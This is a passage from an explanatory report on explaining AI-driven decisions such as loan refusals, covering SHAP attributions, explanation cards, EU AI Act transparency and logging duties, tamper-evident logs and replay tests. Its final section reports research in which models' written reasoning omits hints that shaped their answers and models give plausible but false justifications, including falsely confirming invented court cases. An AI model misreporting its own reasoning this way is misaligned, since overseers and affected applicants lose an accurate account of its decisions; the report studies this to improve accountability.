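The applicant can check this with a calculator and work out all three of the changes above without the lender's help. They can also challenge it on several grounds, such as an income figure that leaves out child benefit or a limit that isn't adjusted for low rent.

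The rule is a true reason only if the model applied it, and the lender's instructions don't prove that it did. In Delaunay's audit, models followed planted rules between 34% and 97% of the time. The lender would do better to check the rule in ordinary software before sending the application to the model. If the application fails there, the lender knows the reason and doesn't need an attribution. If it passes and the model still rejects it, the lender has no rule to cite and has to fall back on a tested counterfactual and a person who can reconsider the case. Any reasons the model writes itself would need testing too.

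The rule fits the EU Court's standard best, because it includes both a principle the lender applied and the data the lender used. The Court suggested that a counterfactual may also be enough. The SHAP letter lists the data without explaining how the lender used them. Its four factors would need no explanation in an American notice, but the US commentary requires a lender that refuses automatically because of a particular factor to disclose that factor. The notice would therefore probably have to mention the ratio of repayments to income, although it could leave out the 40%.

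### Whether an attribution can be part of a reason

There is still a reasonable argument for including attributions. The US commentary accepts what amounts to a SHAP ranking for an additive scorecard, and Article 86 requires only the "main elements" of a decision. An attribution can show applicants which of their data counted, and someone who sees "existing repayments" on the list may realise that the lender has an old figure. The legal requirements also have several parts, so a method may meet some and miss others. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) takes this approach. A legal expert among its authors grouped the Act's provisions into broader explanation requirements, which the authors together translated into demands for faithfulness, robustness and limited complexity. They marked each demand as mandatory, desirable or unspecified,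 and used the results to rank explanation methods by their potential for compliance.

Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that attributions can't support a real challenge to a decision. An applicant who disputes a SHAP value is disputing an approximation from a separate procedure, and the lender can concede the point without reconsidering the decision. An attribution also identifies which inputs had influence, but not whether that influence was justified. BEUC warns that, without clear guidelines, the right in Article 86 could become a "purely formal obligation". It wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and in enough detail to support a complaint to the authorities.

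The information CK received supports this criticism. "Equal weighting" is a kind of attribution, since it describes how much each factor counted, but she could learn almost nothing from it about why she had failed. The SHAP letter has the same weakness, with three of its four factors at 24%. Leonelli also cites earlier work for the view that rights to explanation are weak because they don't require explanations to be faithful, but the Court's words "actually applied" make that harder to maintain in the EU. If a lender's SHAP ranking misdescribes how it reached a decision, the applicant can now argue that the lender hasn't met its obligation.

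Leonelli proposes letting the language model extract the facts and leaving the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a map of variables and their probabilities that experts draw up in advance. In this position paper, Leonelli acknowledges unsolved problems, including how to translate ordinary language into the network's variables. A lender can already use a much simpler version of the same idea by calculating the 40% limit in ordinary software.

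Where no such rule exists, the lender can still use an attribution to choose which factors to test. Before naming a factor in a letter, the lender should replace its value with a typical one and send the application again. In the loan example, replacing income, existing repayments or new repayments changes the result, but replacing the time in the job does not. These four tests would have kept the lender from naming the applicant's time in the job as the main factor. If an application had failed for two separate reasons, the lender would have to replace both values at once to see the result change.

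## What providers should disclose about the limits of explanation

A lender can test whether a higher income would have reversed a refusal. But no test will reliably reveal the instructions the model's provider adds to each request, or show that the provider will replace the model next month. The applicant knows even less, because only the lender knows which changes it tried before writing the refusal letter. Anyone who has to rely on an explanation therefore needs information from up to three parties.

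| Party | What it should state |
|---|---|
| Maker of the hosted model | Which scores the model returns, what hidden text and filters it adds, whether the reasoning it shows is complete, and when the model changes |
| Builder of the system | Its own instructions, the documents it feeds the model, any rules it applies in ordinary software, and how it tested the whole system |
| Issuer of the explanation | The method, parts, score and baseline, how well the result repeats, and which conclusions it doesn't support |

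A lender that writes its own instructions for a hosted model and sends its own refusal letters is both builder and issuer. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts the firms involved into foundation-model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Any of these firms, or an outside consultant, can issue an explanation, so duties that depend on a firm's place in this chain may not cover the issuer.

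### Duties under the AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act covers what the provider of a high-risk system must tell the deployer. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, and a lender that builds one on a hosted model is both its provider and its deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Its instructions for use must state its accuracy, known circumstances that affect it, any changes the provider planned in advance, and the measures that help deployers interpret its outputs.

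The instructions must also, "where applicable", describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output and give deployers the information they need to interpret that output. Because of that qualifier, a builder whose system has no explanation feature could argue that it has nothing to describe. Article 13 also refers to the limitations of the system's performance, not to those of an explanation method. But a builder that supplies SHAP charts would struggle to justify omitting their limits, because the instructions must be complete and correct. No court has tested that reading, because Article 13 doesn't apply yet.

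The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 13 without changing its wording. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, including credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are late in finishing the technical standards. Günther and colleagues expect providers to rely heavily on these standards, because a firm that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to comply with the law. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide that goes through the Article 13 requirements one by one.

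Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a lender's system uses a hosted model, for example, and the model's maker replaces it in 2028, the lender may have to decide whether its own system has changed significantly. It can't do that unless it knows about the replacement.

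The 2026 changes to Article 25 may help the lender get such information. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a firm can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the purpose of an existing AI system. The original provider must then tell the firm about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it targeted technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

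A separate duty, which has no such exception, requires anyone who supplies a model for use in a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amended text names AI models, and an open-source licence doesn't exempt a general-purpose model. Firms that breach either duty can now face fines. This agreement is the natural place for a lender to ask for notice of version changes and a description of hidden inputs.

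Makers of general-purpose models also have documentation duties under Article 53, whatever their customers use the models for. According to the European Commission's *Recital 101* page, these duties exist because firms building on the models need to understand them well enough to integrate them and meet their own legal obligations. The list of required information in ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information* begins with the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, release date and interactions with other software. These facts help an engineer connect the model to a loan system, but they don't show whether the model gives the same answer to the same input or what text its maker adds to the prompt.

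The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included a single form where model makers could record the required information. Such a form makes documents easier to compare, but according to the 2026 regulation, codes of practice have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption of compliance.

The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order firms to explain their AI systems and give the office access to them. This power mainly covers systems built by the company that made the underlying model, or by another company in the same group. A lender that builds on another firm's model generally remains under national supervision.

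### Guidance for American banks

On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance on model risk that American banks had used since 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and places both outside the scope of the new guidance.

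The guidance does cover the validation and monitoring of other models, including those from outside vendors. A bank can therefore use it to check a conventional credit-scoring model it has bought, but it offers no advice on checking a hosted language model that the bank sends applications to. The guidance isn't binding. The OCC states that supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it, and expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

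Banks still need controls for language models despite the exclusion. Roval AI's blog post *SR 26-2 lands* quotes the guidance's next sentence, which tells banks to rely on their own risk management to choose controls for tools it doesn't cover. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* also concludes that bankers will have to sort out many AI questions themselves. Banks must also still give accurate reasons for refusing credit, whichever model they use.

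The OCC's bulletin doesn't define generative AI, so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers decision models like those in Delaunay's audit, which return probabilities rather than text. The supervisors plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, so they may still define the term.

### How explanation cards work

Günther and colleagues give a worked example of what the issuer of an explanation could disclose. To make one of their explanation cards, the issuer calculates how far the explanation holds and states the result in plain language. The issuer has to say what a SHAP value does not mean, so readers no longer need to know this themselves.

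They begin with a counterfactual explanation. A bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income by $5,000 a year, save it all and apply again at 34. Her plan rests on two assumptions about the model:

- Saving more than the required amount, or earning more, won't lead to another refusal (monotonicity).
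- The advice will still work after other facts have changed, such as her age (stability of the counterfactual).

She may also assume that similar applicants would get the same advice, which Günther and colleagues call stability around the input. A complicated model can violate all three assumptions, and she could not tell from the bank's advice.

The card states the range of values for each feature within which the advice holds, called the region of stability. In an example based on German credit data, the model refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the card suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks. It also states that this advice holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, a condition few people would guess. Another card, for a model that predicts income, suggests a master's degree and a 32-hour week. The advice is guaranteed only up to a master's degree, so a doctorate might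 undo the favourable prediction.

Günther and colleagues prove that when the model could be any continuous function, a counterfactual is uninformative by itself but becomes informative when given with such a region around either the applicant or the suggested change. Knowing only that the model is monotonic is not enough to make the counterfactual informative.

The second card is for a doctor who uses SHAP to check a prediction of heart disease. It targets three misreadings of the SHAP values for a 43-year-old patient's age.

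| Misreading | What the doctor might conclude |
|---|---|
| Stability | Similar patients of about 43 have similar SHAP values for age |
| Extrapolation | The value for a 53-year-old is higher, so this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53 |
| Monotonicity | The values rise with age, so the predicted risk rises with age |

The card plots the SHAP values of the patient's 50 nearest neighbours to guard against the first misreading. It adds an envelope to guard against the other two misreadings.

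1. Find the range of each feature among the neighbours. In one card, the region covers men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160.
2. For each neighbour, change only the age, from one end of the range to the other, and record the model's predictions.
3. Shift each resulting curve up or down so that it passes through that neighbour's SHAP value.
4. Draw the highest and lowest points of all the curves as dotted lines.

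If $x_i$ is a neighbour, $\phi(x_i)$ is that neighbour's SHAP value for age and $f(a, x_i^{\text{rest}})$ is the prediction with the age set to $a$, the shifted curve is

$$c_i(a)=f(a,x_i^{\text{rest}})-f(x_i)+\phi(x_i)$$

The SHAP plot is a fair guide to how a change in age would affect the prediction for patients in this region when the envelope is narrow, but not when it is wide. One of the cards reports little more than a very wide envelope, which is still useful to a doctor who would otherwise have trusted the plot.

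### An envelope for a prompt

The same idea works for phrases that are either present or absent. The company can add each phrase to every version of the outage message that lacks it, then report the smallest and largest changes in the score. The table shows these changes for the original model and for the other model described earlier, which has identical Shapley values.

| Phrase | Shapley value, both models | Change in score, original model | Change in score, other model |
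|---|---|---|---|
| A, "the payment page is down" | 0.617 | +0.60 to +0.70 | +0.30 to +0.90 |
| B, "since about nine" | 0.017 | 0 to +0.10 | −0.30 to +0.30 |
| C, "please call me back" | 0.167 | +0.10 to +0.20 | −0.10 to +0.40 |

The ranges show that the original model's values are a good guide to the effect of each phrase, but that the other model's values for B and C are not. The company can compute the ranges without extra queries because it already has all eight scores.

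For a message with twenty phrases, the company could draw 50 random copies and switch each phrase on or off, one at a time, in each copy. That takes 1,050 queries and costs $14.70 at the earlier price of 1.4 cents each, about as much as one attribution. But sampling can miss the most extreme cases, and randomness in the model's answers widens the ranges. If the model returns only labels, a single comparison can show only a change of −1, 0 or +1, so the company would have to repeat each query many times.

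### Where the guarantees run out

The approximate guarantee from Günther and colleagues, described earlier, becomes useless for long prompts. It limits an additive model's mean squared error to $d^2\varepsilon$ for $d$ parts, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest variance that remains in any part's SHAP value once that part's own value is known. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.0001$.

| Parts | Largest possible mean squared error | Square root |
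|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so the mean squared error can't exceed 1, and a bound of 100 is uninformative. The bound is already uninformative at 50 parts. Always predicting the average probability, regardless of the input, gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25.

The bound grows with the square of $d$ because it allows for the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign. Each part leaves an error of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or 0.01, so the total would be about $d\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If the errors were uncorrelated, the mean squared error would be at most $d\varepsilon$. For 1,000 parts that is 0.1, which still allows a typical error of about 0.32 in a probability.

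The worst case for 1,000 parts would fall back to 0.01 only if the leftover variance were 0.00000001, a standard deviation of 0.0001. Estimating even one score that precisely by counting labels could take 25 million answers. Grouping the prompt into ten sections is more realistic, but the company would then have to measure the leftover variance for those sections, and it could be larger.

A related theorem works better for long prompts because its bound doesn't depend on the number of parts. If an additive model stays within $\delta$ of the real one everywhere, no part's leftover variance can exceed $4\delta^2$. So if the exact SHAP values for one phrase have a leftover variance of 0.04, every additive model must be wrong by at least 0.1 somewhere. A card for a long prompt can therefore show that the attribution is a poor summary, even when it can't show that it's a good one.

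The formal test for an informative explanation is also easy to pass. Suppose a model with 20 features gives a patient a score of 0.90, and each SHAP value may vary by 0.04 within the region. The tolerances add up to 0.80, which is below 0.90, so the explanation counts as informative. Yet other patients in the region could score anywhere from 0.10 to 1. Readers should look at the size of the region and the tolerances, both of which a card can state.

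Günther and colleagues tested their cards only on tabular data and tree-based models. They could read the regions of stability directly from a decision tree, but a customer of a hosted language model can only try a sample of changes and report how often the advice failed. Günther and colleagues also leave user studies to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the cards reduce misreadings in practice. The SHAP card needs a plot for every feature, which is already a lot for a busy doctor to read and would be unreadable for a 300-token prompt.

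They argue cautiously that a provider could use the cards to help meet Article 13, and that a deployer could build on them when explaining a decision to an affected person under Article 86. The cards seem well suited to this, because Recital 72 of the AI Act, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for deployers to be able to comprehend a system's "strengths and limitations". But each card describes only one decision, so a provider would still need instructions for use that describe the whole system and explain how to read the cards. A card about a hosted model would also lack the facts that only the model's maker has.

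### What model makers publish now

OpenAI already publishes part of what anyone who issues an explanation needs, including its limits on log-probabilities and its general warning about hidden messages. The evidence about log-probabilities at Anthropic and Google is weaker because it comes from an outside essay, *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*.

Customers can learn from these statements which scores they can compute, but not how far to trust an explanation based on those scores. They have had to find out some of the rest through experiments such as Willison's test for the hidden date. A public list of changes would also have let Chauvin and colleagues check whether the model changes they flagged were real.

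### A specimen disclosure

The company could publish the following about its explanations of "urgent" labels. The facts and figures are invented, and the hosted model in this version returns only labels and a summary of its reasoning.

| Subject | Statement | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The model returns a label without probabilities. Each explanation uses 1,000 copies of the message, with each phrase deleted at random from about half of them. A phrase's value estimates how much its presence raises the chance of "urgent". | A different score or removal rule could change the ranking. |
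| Repeatability | Two phrases count as tied if their values differ by less than 0.09. In ten runs over a week, the top phrase stayed the same for four of five test messages. | Readers can tell which differences may be noise. |
| Version changes | This explanation applies to the model version of 1 August 2026. The maker announces new versions but may change its servers and filters without notice. The company checks for changes every day. | An old explanation may not hold for the current model. |
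| Hidden inputs | The maker adds text that the company can't see, including the current date. Its filters blocked 4 of the 1,000 copies, which the company left out. | Hidden text gets no share of the credit but can affect every value, and leaving out blocked copies can bias the result. |
| Displayed reasoning | The reasoning beside the label is a summary by the maker. It may omit steps that affected the label. | Staff might otherwise treat it as a full record. |
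| Tests | The company's instructions made two code words urgent. In ten test messages that contained both, the explanation ranked both first every time. In 50 ordinary messages, deleting the top phrase changed the label 31 times. | The method can find an obvious cause, but the top phrase often doesn't decide the label. |
| Unsupported conclusions | The explanation doesn't show that deleting the top phrase would change the label, that a low-ranked phrase had no effect, that a similar message would get the same label, or that the label was right. | Readers may well want to draw these conclusions, and each needs its own test. |

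The company set the threshold at 0.09 to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 yes-or-no answers and each phrase present in about half of the copies, the difference between two values has a standard error of up to 0.045, and the threshold is twice that. At $14 per explanation, the 50 repeat runs and ten code-word tests would cost $840. The company could reuse the results for every explanation until the model or the company's instructions change.

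Every statement in the specimen is specific enough for someone to check or act on. A warning that "AI explanations may be inaccurate" applies to every system, so it would not help anyone decide what to do with this one.

The company can fill in the rows on scores, repeatability, tests and unsupported conclusions by itself, but it needs the model's maker to supply most of the information on versions, hidden inputs and reasoning. If the maker won't answer, the company should write "the model's maker has not told us" instead of leaving out the row, because readers would otherwise assume there was nothing to report.

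The full table suits staff and outside auditors. A customer who asks why a message had to wait needs much less, perhaps the main phrase, whether deleting it changed the label, and the name of someone who can look at the message again.

### Secrecy and security

Model makers have reasonable objections to disclosing some of this, because hidden instructions can take months to refine and a competitor could copy them in minutes. Article 25 also protects trade secrets when an original provider has to help a new one. But a company that issues explanations can do a lot without the exact wording. The maker could describe the kinds of text it adds, such as dates, safety rules and length settings, and give the whole hidden text a version number that changes with each edit. The company would then know when to repeat its tests, and the number would reveal nothing about the content. If a dispute depends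 on the exact wording, a court or supervisory authority can examine it in confidence, as the EU's Court of Justice has required for trade secrets in automated decisions.

Security is a stronger objection. Someone who knows exactly what a filter blocks can word a request to get past it, and detailed log-probabilities or full reasoning text can help a competitor cheaply train an imitation of the model. The specimen requires the maker to state whether log-probabilities are available and whether the displayed reasoning is a summary, which takes almost no effort. It doesn't require the maker to release the filter's details, the log-probabilities or the full reasoning.

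An explanation is more reliable if the maker marks each response that a filter has blocked or altered. A refusal is usually obvious, so marking it reveals little, but marking a quietly altered answer could help an attacker learn what triggers the filter. The maker could restrict those marks to customers who have signed an agreement, or to an auditor who runs the tests for them. Article 25 already provides for this kind of targeted access in some cases.

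Providers may also object that they change their systems too often to announce every change. They could instead attach an identifier to each response that changes whenever the model, the hidden prompt or the filters do. A company that sends 1,000 altered copies of an input could then check whether the same version answered all of them, and discard the explanation if not.

Restricted access means that people affected by a decision, such as applicants, can't see the hidden instructions and have to trust an auditor's report that the instructions contain nothing improper. The auditor should therefore at least publish the questions it asked, the dates of its tests and anything the maker refused to show it.

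## What input and output logs can and cannot replace

An input-output log records what a customer sent to a model and what came back, usually with the time, the model version and the settings. An auditor can use it to check what the model received and answered months earlier, which the model's hidden instructions don't show. Many companies keep such logs anyway, and some now treat them as a substitute for the explanations they can't give.

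### Why companies turn to logs

Vendors encourage this. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, a page that promotes the firm's own logging product, offers "immutable audit traces" of every step and enough stored data to reconstruct an incident. Raconteur's *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an "explainability layer" that tags each piece of data with its source, time and history, and links inputs to outputs through consistent identifiers. Most of that layer is record-keeping, with SHAP and LIME added to supply the reasons. (The article also gives June 2026 as the AI Act's deadline for high-risk systems, which is wrong.)

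Others stop at the log. In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*, Christian Debes, head of data analytics and AI at SPRYFOX, says that when a model is confidently wrong and nobody knows why, most teams log the case, perhaps add it to a test set, and move on. This is one practitioner's experience, not a survey, but cost gives teams a clear incentive to stop there. A 2,000-token prompt with a 300-token answer takes up about 9 kilobytes, so a million of them fit in about 9 gigabytes, which costs less than a dollar a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. A million attributions at $14 each would cost $14 million.

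Logging also needs no access to the model's internals, and it suits auditors, who are used to working from records. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, describe a bank's fraud-detection system whose compliance officers want tamper-evident logs so that they can reconstruct any decision to block a card payment. They recommend storing SHAP values for every payment as part of the record. This is feasible because the model is a set of 250 decision trees that the bank runs itself, so each explanation takes less than 50 milliseconds. If the bank used a hosted language model at $14 per explanation, explaining its 4.2 million daily payments would cost about $59 million a day. Storing an attribution also preserves only the method's output at the time and doesn't make it more accurate.

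### What the AI Act requires

Companies also have a legal reason to keep logs. The table lists the AI Act's main logging duties for high-risk systems. It is based on *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act as amended in July.

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
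| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 21(2) | Provider | Give a competent authority access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control, for the same period as in Article 19 |

Other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, can override the six-month minimum. Banks and other regulated financial firms must keep the logs with the records that financial-services law already requires.

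The July amendments postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 without changing their wording. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the recording duty now starts on the same dates as Article 13 (in 2027 or 2028, depending on the system). The amended *Article 113* applies the 2027 date to the whole group of provisions that includes Articles 19 and 26. For AI in regulated products, the amending regulation on EUR-Lex allows the Commission to narrow Articles 12 and 19 where product law already gives equivalent protection. The regulation separately lets the AI Office order the firms it supervises to keep any data and documents the Office needs to check compliance.

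None of these articles requires a log to explain an output. Article 12 requires logging of events that help people notice risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and supervise its operation. It doesn't mention prompts or replies, and it sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, likewise presents a log of model calls as a way to find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and to detect drift. These logs are useful, but they aren't enough to show an applicant why a lender refused her.

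Both retention duties fall on a lender that builds its own system on a hosted model, but they cover only logs under its control. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same limit for the deployer's duty. The lender may never receive the model maker's hidden text, filter decisions and unedited reasoning, so it can meet its legal duty with a log that omits much of what produced the answer. Flux Point Studios, which also sells to this market, warns that a system often outlasts its hosting contract, so a company that relies on its vendor to keep the logs may lose them. Six months may also be too short, because an applicant might complain in the eighth month, after the lender has deleted the log.

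### What a useful entry contains

A lender that wants to investigate complaints needs to log more than the items listed in Article 12. With each row below, the lender can answer a question someone is likely to ask about a particular decision.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Full text sent, including instructions and retrieved documents | What did the model receive from the company? |
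| Full reply, and the version that the customer or employee saw | Did other software change the answer? |
| Time and a unique request number | Which request led to this decision? |
| Model name, version and service address | Which model answered? |
| Temperature and other settings | Could the same request have given another answer? |
| Log-probabilities, if the model returns them | How close was the decision? |
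| Tool calls and their results | What did the model look up or do? |
| Errors, refusals and repeated attempts | Was this the model's first answer or its third? |
| Reasoning text, marked as full or summarised | What reasons did the model write? |
| Reviewer, time spent and action taken | Did a person examine the answer and could they overturn it? |
| Final decision and later outcome | What happened to the applicant, and was the answer right? |

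Companies can easily overlook repeated attempts. If an employee asks the model three times whether to approve a loan, gets two approvals and then a refusal, and saves only the last reply, the log will show only the refusal.

The rows about people matter just as much. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, versions and errors is not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and a model share the work. It proposes also recording when authority passes between them, whether the system's real role matches its declared one, when somebody exercised oversight, how they repaired misunderstandings, and who was responsible for the final decision. This goes further than the article's wording, and the Commission has not endorsed it. But the extra fields would be useful, because a log of only messages and labels looks the same whether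 the engineer in the outage example checks each message carefully or accepts every "urgent" label within two seconds.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* finds a similar weakness in deployers' paperwork. Teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. According to the article, they should instead name a reviewer and document that person's authority, the event that triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

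### Showing that nobody changed the log

A company under investigation may be tempted to edit its own log. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, point out that an ordinary log records only what the institution says happened. The usual remedy is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text and that comes out different if anyone alters the text. Each entry's hash can include the hash of the entry before it:

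$$h_i = H(\text{entry}_i \,\Vert\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\Vert$ joins the two texts. Changing entry 500 changes $h_{500}$ and every hash after it. If the company sends its latest hash to an outside body every night, it can't rewrite last month's entries without producing a mismatch.

A Merkle tree makes it quicker to check a single entry. The company hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating until only one, the root, is left. To check one entry out of 10,000, an auditor needs that entry, the root and 14 other hashes, and doesn't have to see anyone else's application. Kareem and Çeliktaş put a signed packet for each decision into such a tree. The packet ties the prediction to its inputs, its explanation and the policy in force, which stops an institution from choosing a more flattering explanation method later. Their prototype built a tree for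 10,000 records in about a tenth of a second.

The hashes show that an entry hasn't changed since the company made it, but not that the entry was true or that the company logged every request. Kareem and Çeliktaş assume that whoever issues the packets is honest. An auditor can catch some omissions by comparing the log with the model provider's invoices. If the provider billed the lender for 10,240 requests and the log has 10,000 entries, the lender has to account for the other 240.

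### Privacy and zero-retention contracts

The fields that make a log useful to an investigator can also harm applicants if the log leaks. A loan log contains incomes, debts and perhaps illnesses or divorces that applicants mentioned in passing. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, and the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't override this.

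One compromise is to delete the text and keep the hash. The rest of the tree still works, and if the applicant kept a copy of the application, anyone can check that it matches. However, the lender can no longer search the entry or send it to the model again. An outsider can also work out a short text by hashing likely candidates, such as "approved" and "refused", and seeing which one matches. The lender can prevent such guessing by adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it, then deleting that value along with the text.

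Under a zero-retention contract, the model's provider deletes each prompt and reply once it has answered. This reduces the risk of applicants' data leaking from the provider, but the deleted copy may have been the only one that included the hidden instructions and the full reasoning. The lender can still keep its own record of what it sent and received, but if it has promised applicants immediate deletion, nobody will have a record. Articles 19 and 26 don't specify whether a company may avoid the duty to keep logs by agreeing to contracts that leave none under its control. A lender should decide which records must be kept, and who will keep them, before it signs.

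### The same refusals from different causes

Even a complete, unaltered log records only what happened. Suppose a lender's log holds 100 applications from area X and 100 from elsewhere. In area X, 80 applicants have low incomes, and elsewhere 20 do. The model refuses 50% of low-income applicants and 10% of high-income applicants, wherever they live.

| | Low income, refused | High income, refused | All refused |
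|---|---|---|---|
| Area X | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 42 of 100 |
| Elsewhere | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18 of 100 |

In the log, the refusal rate is 42% for applicants from area X and 18% for the others, but the model does not use area in its decisions. A different model that ignored income and refused applicants at those two rates according to area would produce the same totals. An equality officer who saw only the totals might well conclude, wrongly, that the model penalises people for living in area X.

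In this example the log includes income, so the officer can split the applicants as the table does, and the gap disappears within each income group. This is a sensible first step, but the groups soon become small. With 80 low-income applicants in area X and 20 elsewhere, the difference between their refusal rates has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so the officer would miss a real difference of 20 points more often than not. If everyone in area X had a low income and nobody else did, splitting could not separate the effect of income from the effect of area. The officer also has to know what to split by, and in a written application the model may have been influenced by wording that nobody has recorded as a category.

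Kareem and Çeliktaş produced a similar pattern with 10,000 simulated credit applicants. In one version, gender affected applicants' debts and credit scores but had no direct effect on the lending outcome. The model they trained on this data still approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women. They knew there was no direct effect because they had written the simulation. An analyst of real records has to assume which factors influence which, and a wrong assumption can hide discrimination. In another version, they built in a direct penalty for women, and by their measure 43% of decisions depended on it. When they left the direct link out of the assumed causal diagram, that figure fell to 1.2%.

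The raw gap in refusal rates still deserves attention. A lender that refuses 42% of applicants from one area and 18% from another may be acting unfairly even if it considers only income, for example because income poorly predicts who repays. Reviewers can see this gap in a log and ask whether it is unfair, but they cannot see it in an attribution for a single applicant.

### Replay, and when it fails

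The lender can test whether the area itself matters by changing it in the stored prompts and sending them to the model again. This is the nationality test described earlier, applied to logged cases. Sending all 200 applications in both original and edited form takes 400 queries, which cost $5.60 at the earlier price of 1.4 cents each.

If the model uses only income and gives the same answer every time, none of the 200 decisions will change. Provided the applications are a random sample, the lender can then be 95% confident that changing the area alters fewer than 1.5% of decisions. If the model uses only the area, the refusal rate among applicants from area X would drop from 42% to about 18%.

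The lender also runs unedited copies because hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the 50% and 10% are the chances of refusal that each applicant faces every time the lender asks. Rerunning the unedited prompts would then change about 68 of the 200 decisions, even though the area stayed the same. A lender that reran only the edited prompts and counted the changes would attribute all 68 to the area. It should instead compare the refusal rates of the edited and unedited copies.

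The unedited copies also show whether the lender can still replay the original decisions. If they are refused at rates unlike those in the log, the lender is probably testing a different system than the one that made the decisions. The provider may have replaced the model or edited its hidden text, or a search tool may now return other documents. Storing the retrieved documents solves the last problem, but a customer can't restore a model that the provider has withdrawn. The replay then shows how the current system treats area X, which is useful but doesn't settle a complaint about a decision made in March.

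Even with the original model, the edit may not do what the lender intended. The employer's address and the dialling code may still reveal the area, as a surname can reveal nationality. Changing every clue could produce an application that makes no sense, such as one from a ferry worker in a landlocked town. The test also holds income fixed, so it doesn't measure how living in area X affects people's incomes. And it covers only the model, so if a loan officer saw the applicant's area and overruled an approval, resending the prompt won't reproduce her decision.

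### Reasons that the model writes

Many logs also store model-generated reasons for an answer, which a reader may take for the missing explanation. This text may be a justification that an employee requested after the model answered, or the steps that a reasoning model wrote out before answering.

A justification written after the answer is the weaker evidence. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) describes it as another run of the model, which produces plausible text without a record of the calculation behind the first answer. If hidden instructions caused the "urgent" label, the model may still write that the payment page was down, because a sensible person would give that reason. Sarkar recounts how New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given them were real, and it wrongly answered that they were.

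Reasoning that comes before the answer doesn't always influence it, though it can, because the model takes its own earlier text as input. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that forms part of the model's computation from reasoning that mainly rationalises the answer, although the two can look the same in the text.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They add a clue to a question that points to one answer, see whether it affects the model's answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers did this with DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. So when logged reasoning doesn't mention an influence, that alone is poor evidence that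 the influence was absent. The paper also reports a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, although that study used only one type of hint on one set of exam questions.

Measurements of how faithful a model's written reasoning is vary with the test, so there is no single figure. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the result depends on how a clue reaches the model. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), it depends on the classifier that decides whether the reasoning acknowledged the clue. A lender therefore can't apply a percentage from a puzzle test to loan refusals.

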